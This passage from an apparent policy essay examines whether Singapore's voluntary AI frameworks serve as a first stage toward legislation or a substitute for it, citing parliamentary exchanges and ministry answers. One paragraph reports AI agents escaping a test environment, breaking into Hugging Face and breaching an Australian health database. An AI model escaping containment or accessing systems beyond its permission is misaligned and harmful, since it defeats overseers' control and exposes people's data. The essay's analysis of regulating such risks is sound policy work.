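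Turning a framework into **statute** takes longest but binds the most firms. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it said the requirements for high-risk systems derived from its expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. The Act entered into force five years after the guidelines appeared. Singapore's voluntary privacy code also led to a statute.

Technical standards could become another route to binding requirements. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that in April IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency that supports businesses, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. If the ISO and its sister body adopt it, buyers and lawmakers elsewhere could refer to it, and Singapore's testing methods could become binding in places that never considered its frameworks.

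In each of the four examples, an authority in the same jurisdiction gave the framework its force. That authority's power does not carry over when another jurisdiction copies the text. MAS can mark down a bank in Singapore for weak AI controls, but ASEAN has no such power over a bank in Phnom Penh. The copy also doesn't change with the original unless somebody updates it. The central chapter of ASEAN's Guide still has the headings that the PDPC wrote in 2020, when Singapore's banks had only a set of principles to consult.

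### Singapore reviews its own approach

Singapore has also faced questions at home about whether voluntary guidance is enough. In October 2025 Andre Low, an opposition member, asked how the government would regulate AI agents that can act on their own. MDDI (2025) replied that existing laws, such as the Personal Data Protection Act, and guidelines for particular sectors covered many of the risks. In February 2026 another member asked about compulsory content filters and watermarks for high-risk tools. MDDI pointed to its framework and AI Verify and promised to update its policies as standards matured.

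On 6 May, Sylvia Lim, also from the opposition, asked what would trigger a change from the voluntary agent framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) did not name a trigger. It said that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and that it would monitor them with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary.

In its July answer, the ministry went further, saying that the need for regulation depends on how firms deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It said the government will act where those measures fall short and it can design a suitable response, and gave the example of a law against manipulated images and recordings of election candidates. The ministry has since reused these three considerations as a standard answer. When a member asked about compulsory transparency for AI in healthcare, MDDI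 described IMDA's guidelines for chatbots as a "voluntary baseline" and then cited the three considerations.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had also breached a national health database in June. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. At least three Singaporean MPs filed questions about AI agents for parliament's next sitting.

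On 2 October, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, said on social media that AI companies' own safeguards were insufficient because malicious users can download open models and run them without those safeguards (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). Four days later, she told Parliament in writing that no government agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent. She added that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

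On 7 October Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, said the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges" and the government was reviewing how to strengthen its regulatory frameworks. Alex Yam, an MP, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the Singaporean authorities of incidents. Tan did not point to any such duty. He said that Singapore welcomes companies that take responsibility, that local organisations must protect themselves, and that existing rules on incident reporting would remain under review.

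A week later, Singapore was still asking AI companies for reports that a law might have required. K. Shanmugam, the minister responsible for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon to report incidents to governments in real time. Chee (2026), in *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, quotes him as calling the talks "a work in progress". He also said that the companies have the technology and the platforms, and that countries have to work with them. A legal reporting duty in Singapore would again face the problem of its small market.

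In these accounts, the ministers cite foreign incidents but no foreign law. Tan referred only to "international developments". A month later Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, mentioned that China, the United States and Estonia were also exploring trusted identities for AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Officials may well have studied the EU's rules on incident reporting without saying so. But the public record looks more like several governments responding separately to the same alarming breaches than like diffusion.

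### A first stage or a substitute for law?

One interpretation is that Singapore uses voluntary rules as a first stage. Agencies publish guidance, watch what firms do with it, and make binding rules once they know what works. The ministry says it follows this approach, and Singapore's privacy law and the MAS guidelines are examples. Teo's comparison of AI with aviation also supports this interpretation, since airlines follow safety rules because regulators can ground them. There is a good argument for starting with guidance, because a binding rule on AI agents written in January 2026 would have preceded the incidents that taught governments most about how agents fail.

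The other interpretation is that voluntary rules take the place of law. Singapore published its first framework in 2019 and still has no general AI statute. In 2026 it has mostly responded to new risks with more guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the measures in the cyber security agency's June guidance on agents as voluntary. A week after Tan's speech, alongside its testing kit, IMDA announced a cyber security taskforce that will publish guidelines and best practices in the first half of 2027. In November, responding to a proposal for a national registry of AI agents, Lau said the government would first build on emerging industry standards and then assess whether it needed a registry. Relying on guidance also suits IMDA's duty to promote the industry.

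The first-stage interpretation is hard to disprove, because a statute can always come later. Singapore took ten years to replace its voluntary privacy code with a statute. At that pace an AI statute would arrive in about 2029, so seven years without one is still weak evidence against the interpretation. A published trigger for legislation would settle the question, which makes the government's short answer to Sylvia Lim important. The government could have said, for example, that it would legislate if fewer than half of the firms using high-risk AI had tested it by a certain date. That would also have given firms a reason to test and officials a reason to count those that did.

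The evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on the sector. Where a regulator already supervises the firms, as in finance, voluntary texts have been a first stage of regulation. For developers and most companies that use AI, they have been a substitute for AI-specific law, although general laws on privacy, employment and fraud still apply. A country that copied Singapore's text but has no equivalent of MAS may have adopted only the substitute, even if Singapore meant the text as a first stage.
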